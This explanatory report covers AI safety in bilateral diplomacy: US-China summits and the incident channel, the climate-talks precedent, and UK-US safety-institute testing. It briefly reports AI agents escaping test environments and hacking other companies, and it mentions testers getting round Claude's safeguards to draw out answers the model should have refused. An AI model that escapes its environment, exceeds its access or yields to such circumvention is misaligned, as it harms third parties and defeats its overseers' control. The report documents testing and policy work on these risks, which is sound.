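# AI safety in talks between governments on trade and climate

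## How AI risk reaches a meeting between two governments

At their Washington summit in September 2026, US President Donald Trump and Chinese President Xi Jinping discussed lower tariffs on about $30 billion of goods in each direction, Chinese imports of American coal, and a direct line for warning each other of serious AI incidents. The White House listed all three in a single fact sheet, as The Korea Times reported in *Trump, Xi agree to establish AI communication channel* (2026).

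Since 2023 the United States, China, Britain, France and the European Union have all raised AI safety risks in bilateral dialogues that they arranged mainly to discuss trade, investment, energy or climate. A bilateral dialogue is one or more official talks between two governments, which are the only parties to the outcome.

### The risks, and the bodies that test for them

AI safety risks are serious harms that advanced AI systems could cause through misuse, accident, loss of human control or military use. Misuse was prominent in 2026. Singer (2026), in *Trump and Xi Should Tackle a Previously Impossible AI Conversation*, pointed out that the newest models had already found software flaws that experts had missed for decades, and that US Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent had warned of large-scale AI attacks on American banks. As an example of loss of control, Kimmel, a former American diplomat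 writing shortly before the Washington summit, mentioned AI agents that had escaped their test environments and hacked other companies. The main military worry has been the use of AI in decisions to launch nuclear weapons.

Rival governments find some of these topics easier to discuss than others. Kimmel asked seven former US officials with experience of Chinese-American dialogues, and six people active in unofficial talks on AI safety, to rate twelve possible topics for their value and for the chance that governments could make progress on them. Both groups thought cooperation valuable. The former officials thought progress more likely than not on only two topics, nuclear risk and the use of new models to repair flaws in open-source software. The unofficial group was more hopeful about nearly every topic. A sample of thirteen people, most of them Kimmel's own contacts, is weak evidence,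 but the difference between those who had negotiated with Beijing and those who had not is worth keeping in mind.

Several governments have set up AI safety institutes, public bodies that test advanced models. Britain and the United States announced theirs in November 2023 and in 2025 renamed them the AI Security Institute and the Center for AI Standards and Innovation, respectively. Their work includes "red teaming", in which testers try to make a model misbehave so that its developers can fix the weakness. Singer thinks testing methods are the natural place for the United States and China to start, because tests in both countries are still immature and follow few common standards. He would have each side withhold some details, such as the prompts that get a model to disclose sensitive data.

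### From proposal to follow-up

Officials do the early work. When the two sides want a formal agreement, American negotiators usually give the other side a tentative draft, send any counterproposal back to Washington and wait for instructions, according to the State Department's manual for its diplomats. Governments sometimes consult outsiders too. After the Trump-Xi summit in Beijing in May 2026, the US government invited public comments on a new US-China Board of Trade, and Kimmel urged it to invite comments on AI too.

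A fixed date for the leaders' next meeting speeds up work between their governments. At the state dinner in Beijing on 14 May, Trump invited Xi to visit the White House on 24 September (CSIS, *Unpacking President Trump's Visit to China*, 2026). The two presidents also announced that their governments would resume talks on AI. In *From Geneva* (Hass and Edelman, 2026), Hass, who worked on an earlier state visit by Xi, took the announcement as an instruction to officials to have some progress ready by September, since the leaders knew when they would next meet.

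Ministers or national security advisers then negotiate the "deliverables", results prepared in advance for leaders to announce. The Carnegie Endowment (2026) reconstructed this stage from interviews with thirty-three former Biden administration officials. Biden's national security adviser, Jake Sullivan, and China's top diplomat, Wang Yi, used a private channel to set agendas for their presidents and bargain over outcomes. In late summer 2023 they began preparing for the November summit at Woodside, California, where AI safety was on the agenda. In the main trade, China was to act against the chemicals used to make fentanyl, and the United States was to quietly lift sanctions on a Chinese police forensic institute. The American team believed that its counterparts needed something to show their superiors. Before agreeing, it asked intelligence analysts whether lifting the sanctions would affect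 human rights abuses in China, and the analysts judged that the effect would be purely symbolic.

Officials have usually settled much of the result before the leaders meet. American officials, for example, announced plans for the AI incident channel before Trump and Xi met in September 2026 (Kelly, Mishra and Murphy, *Before the first AI crisis*, 2026). The leaders add the authority that ministries need to commit time and staff to the matter afterwards.

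The two governments then publish a joint statement if they have agreed on common wording. Otherwise each issues its own readout, and the two may differ. After the May summit, the White House reported that China would buy at least $17 billion of American farm goods a year, but Beijing did not confirm it. An analyst quoted in Michigan Public's *The aftermath of Trump-Xi summit* (2026) thought China did not want to commit to an arbitrary figure, and he considered the discrepancies minor. Discrepancies matter more for AI, because a whole understanding may rest on one or two sentences, and a promise that only one side has published is hard to rely on.

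Working groups continue the talks after the leaders' summit ends. The Associated Press reported in Fortune's *China and the U.S. agree to set up a new AI safety channel* (2026) that the September summit had brought no major breakthrough, though some experts valued the working groups it made possible as a way to stop problems from escalating. A further exchange on AI was due by November.

### What each form of talk commits a government to

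AI can enter the record of a meeting in at least six forms, none of which normally creates a duty under international law. They can be ranked roughly, from a leader's remark up to a warning channel, by how much work a government takes on and how easily others can notice when that work stops.

Officials can cite something their leader said in a speech or to reporters when they ask their own government for time, money or permission to talk to the other side. The remark does not oblige the government to do anything.

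A line in a readout goes a little further, because a government has given its own account in writing and can expect questions about it later, though the other government has not accepted anything.

Both governments have agreed to the wording of a joint statement. The US Department of Energy's *International Commitments Primer* groups joint statements with memoranda and declarations of principles, which set out political commitments without legal force. A government that ignores one loses some credibility and can have its own words quoted back to it. Agreed wording can still hide disagreement. Kimmel notes that when Xi called in July 2026 for AI that is "secure and controllable", the phrase could refer to protecting users or to protecting China's own technology from foreigners. A 2015 understanding between China and the United States against commercial cyber theft had a related defect, because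 it depended on each government's "intent" and neither trusted the other to judge that.

A standing dialogue requires officials to meet periodically, so in practice each government has to prepare positions and keep knowledgeable people in post. It does not require them to agree or disclose anything, and either side can withdraw. China suspended military, law enforcement and climate talks in 2022 after Nancy Pelosi, then Speaker of the US House of Representatives, visited Taiwan. Nicholas Burns, the US ambassador to China at the time, told Carnegie researchers that Beijing "turns access on and off as punishment or reward".

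A memorandum of understanding sets out what two governments or agencies will each do, such as exchange test methods. Its name does not settle whether it is legally binding. The International Court of Justice, for example, has treated a memorandum between Kenya and Somalia as a binding treaty. *Non-Legally Binding International Agreements* (Fife, 2026) presents draft guidance from the UN's International Law Commission, under which legal status depends on whether the participants intended to bind themselves. A clause that disclaims legal force is "normally sufficient" evidence that they did not, but other provisions may contradict it.

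A memorandum can create duties at home even if it has no legal force abroad. Congress changed the law in 2022 to require the Secretary of State to send it the texts of non-binding instruments likely to have a significant effect on foreign policy, according to the Congressional Research Service's *International Agreements and Non-binding Instruments* (2026). The State Department has reported a multilateral understanding on military AI under this rule. Congress exempted instruments that rest on the authority of the Defense Department or the intelligence agencies, which could include AI arrangements.

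A warning channel requires the most day-to-day work from a government, which has to name a contact point, staff it, decide which events warrant a call, and answer when the other side calls. The difficulty is that it may not answer. When a Chinese surveillance balloon crossed the United States in 2023, Defense Secretary Lloyd Austin tried to reach his counterpart on the two militaries' crisis line, but the Chinese side did not connect the call. According to a former official in the Carnegie study, Beijing explained that the atmosphere "wasn't conducive". Suspicion that a state was behind an AI incident could easily create the same atmosphere.

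### What governments hope to get

One motive for AI safety talks is to learn about the other side. *Renewed US-China AI dialogue serves US security interests* (Chow, 2026) reports that former American officials think such talks give Washington insight into Beijing's advances, risks and vulnerabilities. China can presumably learn as much in return, so Singer wants American officials to work out with AI developers beforehand what they can safely discuss.

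Governments also talk to avoid misreading each other. Edelman, who has spent seven years in unofficial talks with Chinese experts, says both sides worry that AI could help the two countries drift into a conflict neither intends. He argues that they can hold such talks without trusting each other, as long as they recognise a shared interest.

Other motives have less to do with safety. Kimmel lists several reasons a government might want to talk and do nothing: to add a deliverable to an otherwise contentious list of outcomes, to look like a "responsible power", or to delay binding rules. AI suits all of these because an agreement to keep talking sounds serious but requires little of either government.

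A government may also hope that goodwill on AI will bring market access, investment or chips. According to Singer, the Chinese delegation came to the first official Chinese-American AI talks, in Geneva in 2024, aiming to get export controls lifted. These controls forbid certain sales abroad or require a licence for them, and here they mainly concern advanced AI chips. Singer calls the possible bargain "chips for safety" and thinks Washington should refuse it. Such a bargain is an example of issue linkage, which means making progress on one subject depend on progress on another.

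### Why the lead ministry matters

The choice of ministry affects who attends, what they understand and what they can offer. A foreign ministry knows how to run a negotiation but may have no power over the subject. On fentanyl, for example, the Chinese Foreign Ministry could not direct drug enforcement, which was the Ministry of Public Security's responsibility. The former officials in the Carnegie study found that requests moved through the Chinese system once the two presidents had taken them up. Responsibility for AI is split among at least as many offices, and different ones often handle testing, chip licences and military use.

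The 2024 Geneva meeting is the standard example of mismatched delegations. The Americans brought technical experts to discuss extreme risks and the Chinese brought foreign policy specialists, so the two sides, as Singer puts it, expected different conversations. Hass calls the meeting "shambolic" and blames poor preparation more than the choice of people. Both explanations can be true, since proper preparation would have shown each side who was coming and why.

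In 2026, economic officials took over the AI talks between the US and China. The Washington Examiner's *US and China reportedly set to have artificial intelligence talks in September* named Bessent as the expected American lead, and by 21 September the two countries' teams had discussed AI during their economic and trade consultations, according to China Daily's *Chinese, US teams hold dialogues on AI related issues* (2026). A finance minister has easy access to the leader and a working channel to the other government, but he also negotiates tariffs in the same meeting, which creates an obvious temptation to trade concessions on one subject for concessions on the other. A technology ministry would be less tempted to do this, but would probably have less influence. MacCarthy and Schonander (2026), in *How the US and China can cooperate to reduce urgent AI risks*, recommend pairing senior officials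 with technical experts in each delegation and leaving export controls off the AI agenda.

### Unofficial and mixed talks

Diplomats call formal meetings between officials Track 1, talks led by experts outside government Track 2, and meetings that bring officials and outsiders together Track 1.5. Edelman values Track 2 for its deniability, because participants can try out an idea that their governments can then adopt or disown. Participants also have time for long studies, unlike serving officials, but they cannot commit a state to anything. One documented Track 1.5 meeting took place in Beijing on 25 August 2026, a month before the Washington summit. The Chinese Communist Party's International Department and the Asia Society, an American organisation, hosted about 40 officials, scholars and business figures (Feng, *Third China-US Track 1.5 Dialogue held in Beijing*, 2026). The programme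 included AI alongside political trust and trade (Global Times, *Third China-US Track 1.5 Dialogue held in Beijing focuses on political trust*, 2026).

### The cases in order of date

- November 2014: Barack Obama visits Beijing, the climate precedent.
- June 2023: Britain and the United States announce the Atlantic Declaration, an economic partnership.
- November 2023: Biden and Xi meet at Woodside.
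- May 2024: Xi makes a state visit to France.
- May 2024: American and Chinese officials hold AI talks in Geneva.
- November 2024: Biden and Xi meet in Lima.
- March 2025: Britain's energy secretary, Ed Miliband, visits Beijing.
- July 2025: The European Union and China hold a summit in Beijing.
- September 2025: Britain and the United States sign the Technology Prosperity Deal.
- October 2025: Trump and Xi meet in Busan, South Korea.
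- January 2026: Britain's prime minister, Keir Starmer, visits Beijing.
- May 2026: Trump and Xi meet in Beijing.
- September 2026: Trump and Xi meet in Washington.
- November 2026: The month for which Trump and Xi agreed in Washington to meet again, at the Asia-Pacific Economic Cooperation summit in Shenzhen.

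## The US-China climate talks as a precedent

The climate talks between the United States and China are the closest precedent for talks between them on AI. In 2013 the two governments opened a dialogue on climate change within their yearly economic talks, and over the next decade they agreed on joint statements, published targets and appointed special envoys. The dialogue has broken down three times, once when China suspended it over Taiwan and twice when an American president pulled out of the Paris Agreement, the 2015 accord under which countries set their own targets for greenhouse gas emissions.

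### A working group inside the economic talks

In April 2013, during John Kerry's first trip to China as US Secretary of State, the two governments announced a Climate Change Working Group, to be led by Todd Stern, the American climate envoy, and Xie Zhenhua, a vice chairman of China's economic planning commission. According to Xinhua's text of the *Joint China-US Statement on Climate Change* (2013), the group was to prepare for that summer's Strategic and Economic Dialogue, a yearly meeting of senior officials from both countries. The group had about three months to review existing cooperation, find new projects and report to the leaders' special representatives.

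The working group met the deadline. On 10 July the State Department announced five joint initiatives in its *U.S.-China Climate Change Working Group Fact Sheet* (2013). They covered vehicles, carbon capture, energy efficiency, smart electricity grids and the collection of greenhouse gas data, according to a summary by IISD, an environmental research institute.

In the April statement, the two governments also said climate cooperation could become a "pillar" of their relationship, build trust and lead to wider collaboration. By 2021, Beijing was arguing instead that the rest of the relationship had to improve before climate cooperation could last.

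### The targets of November 2014

Barack Obama and Xi Jinping announced their countries' climate targets in Beijing on 12 November 2014, at the end of a regional summit. In the *U.S.-China Joint Announcement on Climate Change* (2014), the United States said it intended to cut its emissions to 26 to 28 per cent below their 2005 level by 2025, and to make its best efforts to reach 28 per cent. China said it intended its carbon dioxide emissions to peak around 2030, or earlier if possible, and non-fossil fuels to supply about 20 per cent of its primary energy by 2030.

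The announcement followed months of bilateral talks, according to the White House's *U.S.-China Joint Announcement on Climate Change and Clean Energy Cooperation*, and China had never before agreed to peak its emissions. To meet its target, the United States would have to cut emissions by 2.3 to 2.8 per cent a year from 2020, about twice the earlier pace. China would have to add 800 to 1,000 gigawatts of nuclear, wind, solar and other zero-emission capacity, more than all its coal-fired plants could then produce.

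Both governments stated only what they "intended" to do, and neither made its target conditional on the other's. That made agreement easier, since each could choose a figure that suited its own plans, but it also exposed the presidents to the criticism that they had promised little. Fortune's *U.S., China put on rare show of unity over carbon emissions* (2014) made roughly that criticism. The Chicago Sun-Times's *U.S., China unveil climate change pact* (2014) reported the opposite complaint from Mitch McConnell, about to become Senate majority leader, who called the agreement an "unrealistic plan", and praise from Nancy Pelosi, then leader of the House Democrats.

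Because the targets were public and had dates, outsiders could check whether they were met. American emissions have fallen to 17.2 per cent below the 2005 level, well short of the goal, according to USC Dornsife, a college of the University of Southern California. China looks likely to do better. The International Energy Agency expects China's energy-related emissions to peak before 2030, as Carbon Brief reported in *China Briefing 26 November 2026* (2026). The comparison somewhat favours China, because its target allowed emissions to keep rising for about fifteen years while the United States had to make cuts.

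In the 2014 announcement, the two governments also promised to encourage trade in clean energy technology, and two American cabinet secretaries were to lead a business mission to China the following April. This trade served both commercial and climate goals, since American firms could sell equipment that would reduce Chinese emissions. Advanced AI chips are a harder case, because selling them could add to the risks that Washington wants to reduce.

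The two presidents hoped that their announcement would encourage other countries to publish targets before the Paris conference of 2015. In the White House's *U.S.-China Climate Change Cooperation Outcomes* (2016), the Obama administration described their leadership as a "major contributor" to the Paris Agreement. The administration was judging its own work, though the order of events is consistent with its claim. In 2017 Donald Trump announced that the United States would leave the agreement, and American climate diplomacy lapsed for four years.

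### Kerry and Wang on compartmentalisation

Joe Biden moved to rejoin the Paris Agreement as soon as he took office in January 2021, and he made John Kerry his climate envoy. A week later, a reporter asked Kerry how he would get China to negotiate when relations were so poor. Kerry said the disputes over intellectual property, market access and the South China Sea would "never be traded for anything that has to do with climate", according to the White House transcript (2021). He called climate "a critical standalone issue", since China produced about 30 per cent of the world's emissions and the United States about 15 per cent. He said it was therefore urgent to "find a way to compartmentalize".

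Compartmentalisation means keeping talks on one subject going whatever happens in the rest of the relationship. Kerry promised that climate talks would continue despite the other disputes, and that the United States would not make concessions in those disputes to keep the talks going. The second promise reassured Americans who feared he would be too lenient with Beijing to get a climate deal. It also meant that China could expect nothing in other areas in return for helping Washington with one of its priorities.

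Beijing rejected the idea within a day, as The China Project reported in *Beijing rejects idea of climate as 'standalone issue' in U.S.-China relations* (2021). The new US Secretary of State, Antony Blinken, had just confirmed that he considered China's treatment of the Uyghurs to be genocide. The Global Times, a nationalist state newspaper, argued that the United States could not partner with China and confront it at the same time. Even so, Kerry and Xie, by then China's climate envoy, met in Shanghai in April and issued the *China-U.S. Joint Statement Addressing the Climate Crisis* (2021).

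Foreign Minister Wang Yi gave a fuller reply on 1 September 2021, when he spoke by video link to Kerry, who was in Tianjin for climate negotiations. Wang said the Americans wanted climate to be an "oasis" in the relationship, but that an oasis surrounded by desert would sooner or later become desert too. According to the readout from China's Ministry of Foreign Affairs, *Wang Yi Meets with U.S. Special Presidential Envoy for Climate John Kerry* (2021), climate cooperation "cannot be divorced from the overall situation of China-U.S. relations". Wang asked Washington to stop treating China as a threat and to act on lists of demands Beijing had already presented.

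Yang Jiechi, a more senior Communist Party official, repeated the message in a separate video call with Kerry. He said that cooperation had to be "two-way and mutually beneficial" and that the United States should "rectify wrongdoings", according to the ministry's *Yang Jiechi Meets with U.S. Special Presidential Envoy for Climate John Kerry* (2021). Kerry replied that climate was not a geostrategic weapon, Reuters reported in *U.S. climate envoy Kerry urges China to keep politics out*.

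Wang's remark was both a forecast and a threat, since China could itself decide when to end the cooperation. But it was not a refusal to cooperate, and the two governments agreed on another joint statement ten weeks later.

### From Glasgow to Sunnylands

The United States and China released the *U.S.-China Joint Glasgow Declaration on Enhancing Climate Action in the 2020s* (2021) on 10 November, during the UN climate conference in Glasgow. It focused less on national emissions targets than the 2014 announcement had, and more on procedure. The governments planned a new working group that would meet regularly, and a meeting in the first half of 2022 on how to measure and reduce methane. China promised a national methane plan and said it would begin to phase down coal consumption during its next five-year plan. Both countries intended to put forward their 2035 targets in 2025.

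After Nancy Pelosi's visit to Taiwan, the Chinese Foreign Ministry published eight countermeasures on 5 August 2022 in *The Ministry of Foreign Affairs Announces Countermeasures* (2022). It cancelled three sets of military talks and suspended cooperation on illegal immigrants, legal assistance, transnational crime, drugs and climate.

China suspended climate talks with the US in 2022 over Nancy Pelosi's visit to Taiwan, not over a climate dispute. A senior climate expert quoted in Hou's *China suspends climate talks with US* (2022) gave the Chinese justification that any cooperation required political trust, which the visit had damaged. The Diplomat's *China Suspends Military Dialogues, Climate Change Talks With US* (2022) observed that Beijing had cut off engagement on top priorities of the Biden administration. Suspending the talks was useful as a punishment because Washington valued them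 so highly, and an AI dialogue could become a target for the same reason.

Climate talks resumed as part of a wider repair of relations that began when Biden and Xi met in Bali in November 2022. Kerry visited Beijing the following July, after Blinken and Treasury Secretary Janet Yellen had gone there to steady the relationship (Hong Kong Free Press, *Tackling climate crisis requires new definition of China-US cooperation, John Kerry says*, 2023). California governor Gavin Newsom made a climate-themed trip to China in October, and Kerry and Xie met at the Sunnylands estate in California in early November (Li, *Analysis on U.S.-China Sunnylands Statement*). This sequence supports Wang's view better than Kerry's, because the climate talks recovered when the relationship did.

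The two governments published the *Sunnylands Statement on Enhancing Cooperation to Address the Climate Crisis* on 14 November 2023, the day before Biden and Xi met at Woodside. In it, they decided to "operationalize" the working group they had planned in the Glasgow declaration two years earlier. CSIS's *What the Sunnylands Statement Means for U.S.-China Climate Cooperation* blamed wider geopolitical rifts for the delay in carrying out that declaration.

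The two envoys would lead the group together, and technical work on methane would start immediately. Each country aimed to advance at least five large carbon capture projects by 2030. Their 2035 targets would cover the whole economy and all greenhouse gases. This was a real step for China, whose 2014 pledge to peak emissions applied only to carbon dioxide. The governments also supported efforts to triple the world's renewable energy capacity by 2030, but set no date for ending coal power.

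The dialogue continued after both sides changed envoys. John Podesta and Liu Zhenmin led the working group when it met in Washington on 8 and 9 May 2024, according to Tsinghua University's *Readout on Meeting of the U.S.-China Working Group on Enhancing Climate Action*. The Geneva AI talks took place the same month.

### What is left in 2026

At the January 2021 briefing, a reporter also asked Kerry why other countries should trust American promises after Trump's withdrawal. Kerry predicted that within four years markets, finance and technology would have moved so far that no future politician could undo the change. Beijing seriously doubted that American commitments would last, according to an Asia Society analysis. In early 2025 Trump announced a second withdrawal, as Gibson recounts in *US government may be abandoning the global climate fight*.

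The two governments had built their joint texts around the Paris process since 2014, so the withdrawal removed most of what their envoys had in common. The United States stayed away from the UN climate conference in Belém, Brazil, in November 2025, where Liu condemned its "bad example", according to E&E News' *China's top envoy blasts EU climate goals and Trump's 'bad example'*. China has meanwhile used the same format with others, including with France the week after Trump was in Beijing. A new Chinese-French working group on climate and the environment first met there on 20 May 2026, according to the French Foreign Ministry's *France-China Working Group on Addressing Climate and Environmental Challenges* (2026).

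Washington and Beijing still discuss energy, but mainly as fuel. Coal was one of the items at their September 2026 summit. Carbon Brief reported that on 19 November, alongside the Asia-Pacific summit in Shenzhen, the United States, China and Russia agreed to produce and supply more refined petroleum products, but without specifics or a timetable. Scholars told The Politic for *Collaboration in the Face of Competition* that some climate research between the two countries continues at universities and with local governments. Li, in *Climate Diplomacy with Chinese Dimensions*, argues that major powers that once cooperated on climate now regard it as a source of economic tension.

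Kerry wanted to keep climate talks separate from quarrels over trade, human rights and territory. That separation would not have prevented the United States from leaving the climate agreement in 2017 and again in 2025, because its president rejected the agreement itself.

### What an AI channel can copy

Named envoys are probably the easiest feature to copy. Xie led the Chinese side in 2013, 2021 and 2023, and Kerry took part first as Secretary of State and then as envoy. After each interruption, the talks therefore resumed between people who knew the subject and each other. A minister who handles AI alongside tariffs would struggle to give it as much attention.

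A working group is also easy to set up, but the climate talks suggest that it needs a deadline for reporting. The 2013 group had three months and produced five projects. The Glasgow group had no fixed date for its first meeting, and two years later the governments were still bringing it into operation, although the suspension was partly to blame.

Governments could publish targets for AI as well. Each might commit, for instance, to test its most capable models for specified dangers before release and to report every year how many it had tested. They could do this without a treaty or each other's consent. As in 2014, a government might choose a target it expected to meet anyway, but others could at least hold it to that target.

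Checking whether a country is keeping a pledge is much harder for AI than for climate. Outsiders can estimate a country's carbon dioxide emissions from the fuel it burns, and satellites can detect large methane leaks. Even so, the US and China worked on greenhouse gas data in 2013 and were still planning better methane measurement in 2021. Satellites can also see large data centres, but a data centre's size is only a rough guide to what the models inside it can do. Someone has to test the models to find out, and a tester who finds nothing dangerous may have used the wrong prompts. A government that wanted to verify its rival's pledge would therefore need access to models that companies and armed forces have strong reasons to keep secret.

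## Britain and the United States: AI safety inside an economic partnership

Britain's AI safety institute has tested leading American models before their release. The companies grant this access voluntarily, and it is more than a rival government could expect. The British and American governments have supported this work since 2023, partly through agreements about trade, energy and investment. In December 2025 a dispute over British taxes and food rules held up the newest of those agreements. In September 2026, for a different reason, the White House asked companies to delay British testing.

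### Sunak's visit to Washington

Prime Minister Rishi Sunak met President Joe Biden at the White House on 8 June 2023. He wanted American support for a global summit on AI safety that he planned to host that autumn. Most of the leading AI developers were American, so a summit without the American government would have achieved little. He also wanted British firms to benefit from the Inflation Reduction Act, a 2022 American law that subsidised clean energy.

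The law offered buyers of electric cars a tax credit of up to $7,500. Half of it depended on where the battery's minerals came from, and the rules favoured the United States and its free trade partners. Britain had no free trade agreement with the United States, and Biden was not offering one. Japan had signed a narrower agreement on critical minerals that March to get around this, and Britain hoped to do the same.

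In *The Atlantic Declaration*, a joint statement and action plan, Sunak and Biden promised to speed up cooperation on AI, with a focus on its "safe and responsible development". The United States welcomed Sunak's summit and committed to attend "at a high level". The summit was to explore, among other things, ways to evaluate and monitor the risks of the most advanced systems.

The two governments said they would immediately begin negotiating an agreement on cobalt, graphite, lithium, manganese and nickel, so that British supplies could count towards the tax credit. They also planned to choose, by the end of 2023, steps to expand clean energy supply chains, and to run exercises to test how well the supply of batteries and offshore wind equipment could withstand a shock. They launched a civil nuclear partnership too, which World Nuclear News treated as the main news for its industry in *US-UK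 declaration includes nuclear partnership*.

The United States also had requests. It was preparing to restrict American investment in sensitive technologies in "countries of concern", and Britain agreed to consult businesses on how to respond to the same risks. Britain also said it would consult on updating its export controls.

Sunak got what he wanted on AI within five months, when Vice President Kamala Harris attended the summit at Bletchley Park. He did not get the minerals agreement, which the two governments had still not concluded when Biden left office in January 2025. Congress later ended the tax credit for cars bought after September 2025. The AI request was much easier to grant, because sending a vice president to a conference required no legislation and hurt no American industry. A minerals agreement needed consultation with Congress and could have exposed American producers to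 more competition. The declaration did not make progress on AI depend on progress on minerals, so the failure to conclude a minerals agreement did not hold back progress on AI.

Senior officials from the White House and Downing Street were to review the whole plan twice a year. Jake Sullivan and his British counterpart, Tim Barrow, led one of these meetings, according to the UK government's *Atlantic Declaration Action Plan*. AI therefore stayed with national security advisers, who could discuss it without also bargaining over tariffs.

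### The 2024 memorandum and the joint tests

On 1 April 2024 the British technology secretary, Michelle Donelan, and the US commerce secretary, Gina Raimondo, signed a memorandum of understanding solely about AI safety. The UK government's *Collaboration on the safety of AI* (2024) describes it as a "more detailed basis" for a partnership between the two countries' AI safety institutes.

Donelan told Parliament that the institutes would build an "interoperable" programme of work, according to the UK Parliament's *UK-US Partnership on AI safety research* (2024). This meant each should be able to understand and use the other's results. The institutes planned to take a shared approach to evaluating models, run at least one joint test of a publicly available model, and explore staff exchanges.

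The British and American AI safety institutes then tested two models before release. They published joint results in November 2024 for an upgraded version of Claude 3.5 Sonnet, made by the American company Anthropic, and in December for o1, made by its competitor OpenAI. Each institute ran its own tests of whether the models could help with dangerous biology, carry out cyberattacks, or write software and do AI research.

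On a set of 40 public cybersecurity challenges, o1 solved 45 per cent and the best of the earlier models tested solved 35 per cent. American testers also tried known methods for getting round Claude's safeguards, and in most cases the model gave answers it should have refused. Both institutes treated their findings as preliminary, because they had limited time and a different team might have got each model to do more.

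Two allies could thus examine the same unreleased model, compare results and publish them without disclosing the company's secrets. They had two advantages that the United States and China lack: their officials already shared intelligence, and the companies wanted to cooperate with both governments.

### New names in 2025

Britain renamed its AI Safety Institute the AI Security Institute in February 2025. Peter Kyle, then technology secretary, announced the change at the Munich Security Conference. He said the institute would concentrate on risks with security implications, such as cyberattacks, fraud, child abuse and help with making weapons, and would not focus on bias or freedom of speech. Earlier that week, Britain had joined the United States in declining to sign the declaration of an international AI summit in Paris.

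The American institute became the Center for AI Standards and Innovation in June. Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick complained that officials had used national security as a cover for censorship and regulation. The center would still test models for dangers such as cyberattacks and biological weapons, but it would also assess foreign AI systems and oppose what he considered unnecessary foreign regulation of American technology. Lutnick had thus given the center a role in commercial policy, while Kyle had mostly narrowed the range of risks his institute would study.

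The two bodies kept cooperating after the renaming. In September 2025 OpenAI reported that the American center had found two previously unknown security flaws in ChatGPT Agent and that the British institute had tested the company's safeguards against biological misuse. Dropping "safety" from the names may even have protected the partnership, since the Trump administration associated the word with regulation.

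The American center has since had trouble keeping a leader. Its head, Chris Fall, resigned in July 2026 after three months in the job and gave no public reason, according to *Trump's head of AI safety agency just resigned* (Collins, 2026).

### The Technology Prosperity Deal

Britain and the United States signed the Technology Prosperity Deal on 18 September 2025, during a state visit by Trump. It is a non-binding memorandum on AI, nuclear energy and quantum computing.

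The AI part of the White House's *Memorandum of Understanding* has eight items. The two governments planned joint research programmes to apply AI to biotechnology, cancer, rare diseases and nuclear fusion. Their space agencies were to develop AI models for missions to the Moon and Mars. Other items covered computing infrastructure, workers' skills, "pro-innovation" policy, and exports of chips, data centres and models.

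AI testing came last. The British institute and the American center were to advance "a shared mission to promote secure AI innovation" by improving standards and measurement methods, studying what the most advanced models can do, and exchanging staff. Much of this was already in the 2024 memorandum. The new text included no commitment to joint tests, and the word "safety" appears only once, in the part on nuclear energy.

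The nuclear commitments were more specific than the clause on AI testing, which had no date or quantity that officials could check. The governments aimed to complete reviews of reactor designs within two years and to license sites within one. They wanted to stop relying on Russian nuclear fuel by the end of 2028. On quantum computing, they planned a taskforce to compare the performance of different machines, a competition to find useful algorithms, and an exchange programme for companies.

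Michael Kratsios, Trump's science and technology adviser, emphasised sales. In the White House's *President Trump Signs Technology Prosperity Deal with United Kingdom* (2025), he said the United States was "exporting its world-class tech stack", meaning everything from chips to finished AI models.

American companies announced £31 billion of investment in Britain at about the same time, mostly for AI infrastructure. Microsoft accounted for £22 billion and Google for £5 billion, according to TechRepublic's *US Puts £31B Tech Deal With UK on Hold*. Kaye reports in *UK and U.S unveil landmark tech pact with £250bn investment surge* that the British government claimed £250 billion of investment for the state visit as a whole. These were the companies' own plans, and the memorandum did not commit either government to spend anything.

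The memorandum would take effect only "alongside substantive progress" on the Economic Prosperity Deal, a trade agreement that the two countries had reached in May 2025. The deadlines for setting up a ministerial working group and holding yearly reviews would not start to run until then. Some officials began work anyway. On the day of the signing, NTIA (2025), the American agency for telecommunications policy, announced a further memorandum on implementing the deal.

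This condition subjected AI cooperation to issue linkage, which the Atlantic Declaration had avoided, and tied the new deal to an existing dispute. When the trade agreement was announced in May, the US Trade Representative had already complained that Britain would not "fully address" its tax on large technology companies, according to USTR's *Fact Sheet*.

The United States signed similar technology deals with Japan on 28 October 2025 and South Korea on 29 October, during Trump's trip to Asia. Each deal paired the American center with the partner's AI safety institute to work on measurement, standards and a better understanding of advanced models, much as the British text did. The United States agreed to this although both institutes had kept "safety" in their names. The similarity of the texts suggests that AI testing had become a standard part of American technology deals. It was easy to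 include because each partner already had an institute and the clause set no targets.

### The pause of December 2025

Washington suspended work on the British deal during the week of 8 to 15 December, less than three months after the signing. British officials confirmed the pause on 16 December, according to *US-UK Tech Prosperity Deal*, an analysis by the London research institute BISI. Kratsios said that work would resume once Britain had made substantial progress on its trade commitments. Free Malaysia Today's *UK looks to restart cooperation after US suspends tech deal* (2025) reported that the British government said it was focused on restarting talks promptly.

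BISI considers the digital services tax the most contentious of the disputes behind the pause. Britain charges large companies 2 per cent of the revenue they earn from British users of search engines, social media and online marketplaces. The tax raises about £800 million a year, mainly from American firms. Trump has called such taxes "overseas extortion", but the British government kept the tax in its November 2025 budget.

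American negotiators also wanted Britain to relax its food standards, which include a ban on chlorine-washed chicken, and objected to British rules on industrial goods. IT Pro's *UK's 'Tech Prosperity Deal' with US hits rocky ground* lists the Online Safety Act, a British law that requires internet companies to protect users from harmful content, as another source of dispute. None of these disputes was about testing advanced AI models.

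BBC News' *Negotiations over US-UK tech deal stall* (2025) reported that the companies' investment plans were believed to be unaffected, but a plan to remove American tariffs on British steel was also on hold. Allie Renison, a former government trade adviser, blamed a "piecemeal approach" in which the two governments had linked separate parts of their trade relationship. She thought the pause was probably little more than posturing.

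The pause does not seem to have stopped cooperation between the institutes. Their 2024 memorandum predated the trade deal and did not include the new condition, and the BBC mentioned no halt to testing. American companies kept giving the British institute early access to models in 2026. Still, the pause may have delayed work that depended on the new deal, such as extra staff exchanges, and it certainly delayed the ministerial group that would have supervised that work.

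### A partial restart

In February 2026 Christy reported for Reuters, citing the Financial Times, that officials had tentatively restarted work on the deal and begun to discuss civil nuclear technology and a joint summit on fusion. The report did not mention AI, which had been the main part of the September announcement.

According to Kirkwood (2026) in *The UK-US Tech Deal Exposes the Limits of Britain's AI Ambitions*, the revival was still only partial by late October. The two sides still disagreed over the digital services tax and online safety. Companies had abandoned some of the investment announced with the deal, and much of the British public opposed the data centres it was meant to encourage.

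Before Andy Burnham succeeded Keir Starmer as prime minister in 2026, he suggested that he would enforce technology rules more strictly. Days before he took office, British diplomats tried to reassure Trump's officials that he would not target American technology companies, as PoliticsHome reported in *UK Diplomats Sought To Reassure US Over Tech Policy* (2026).

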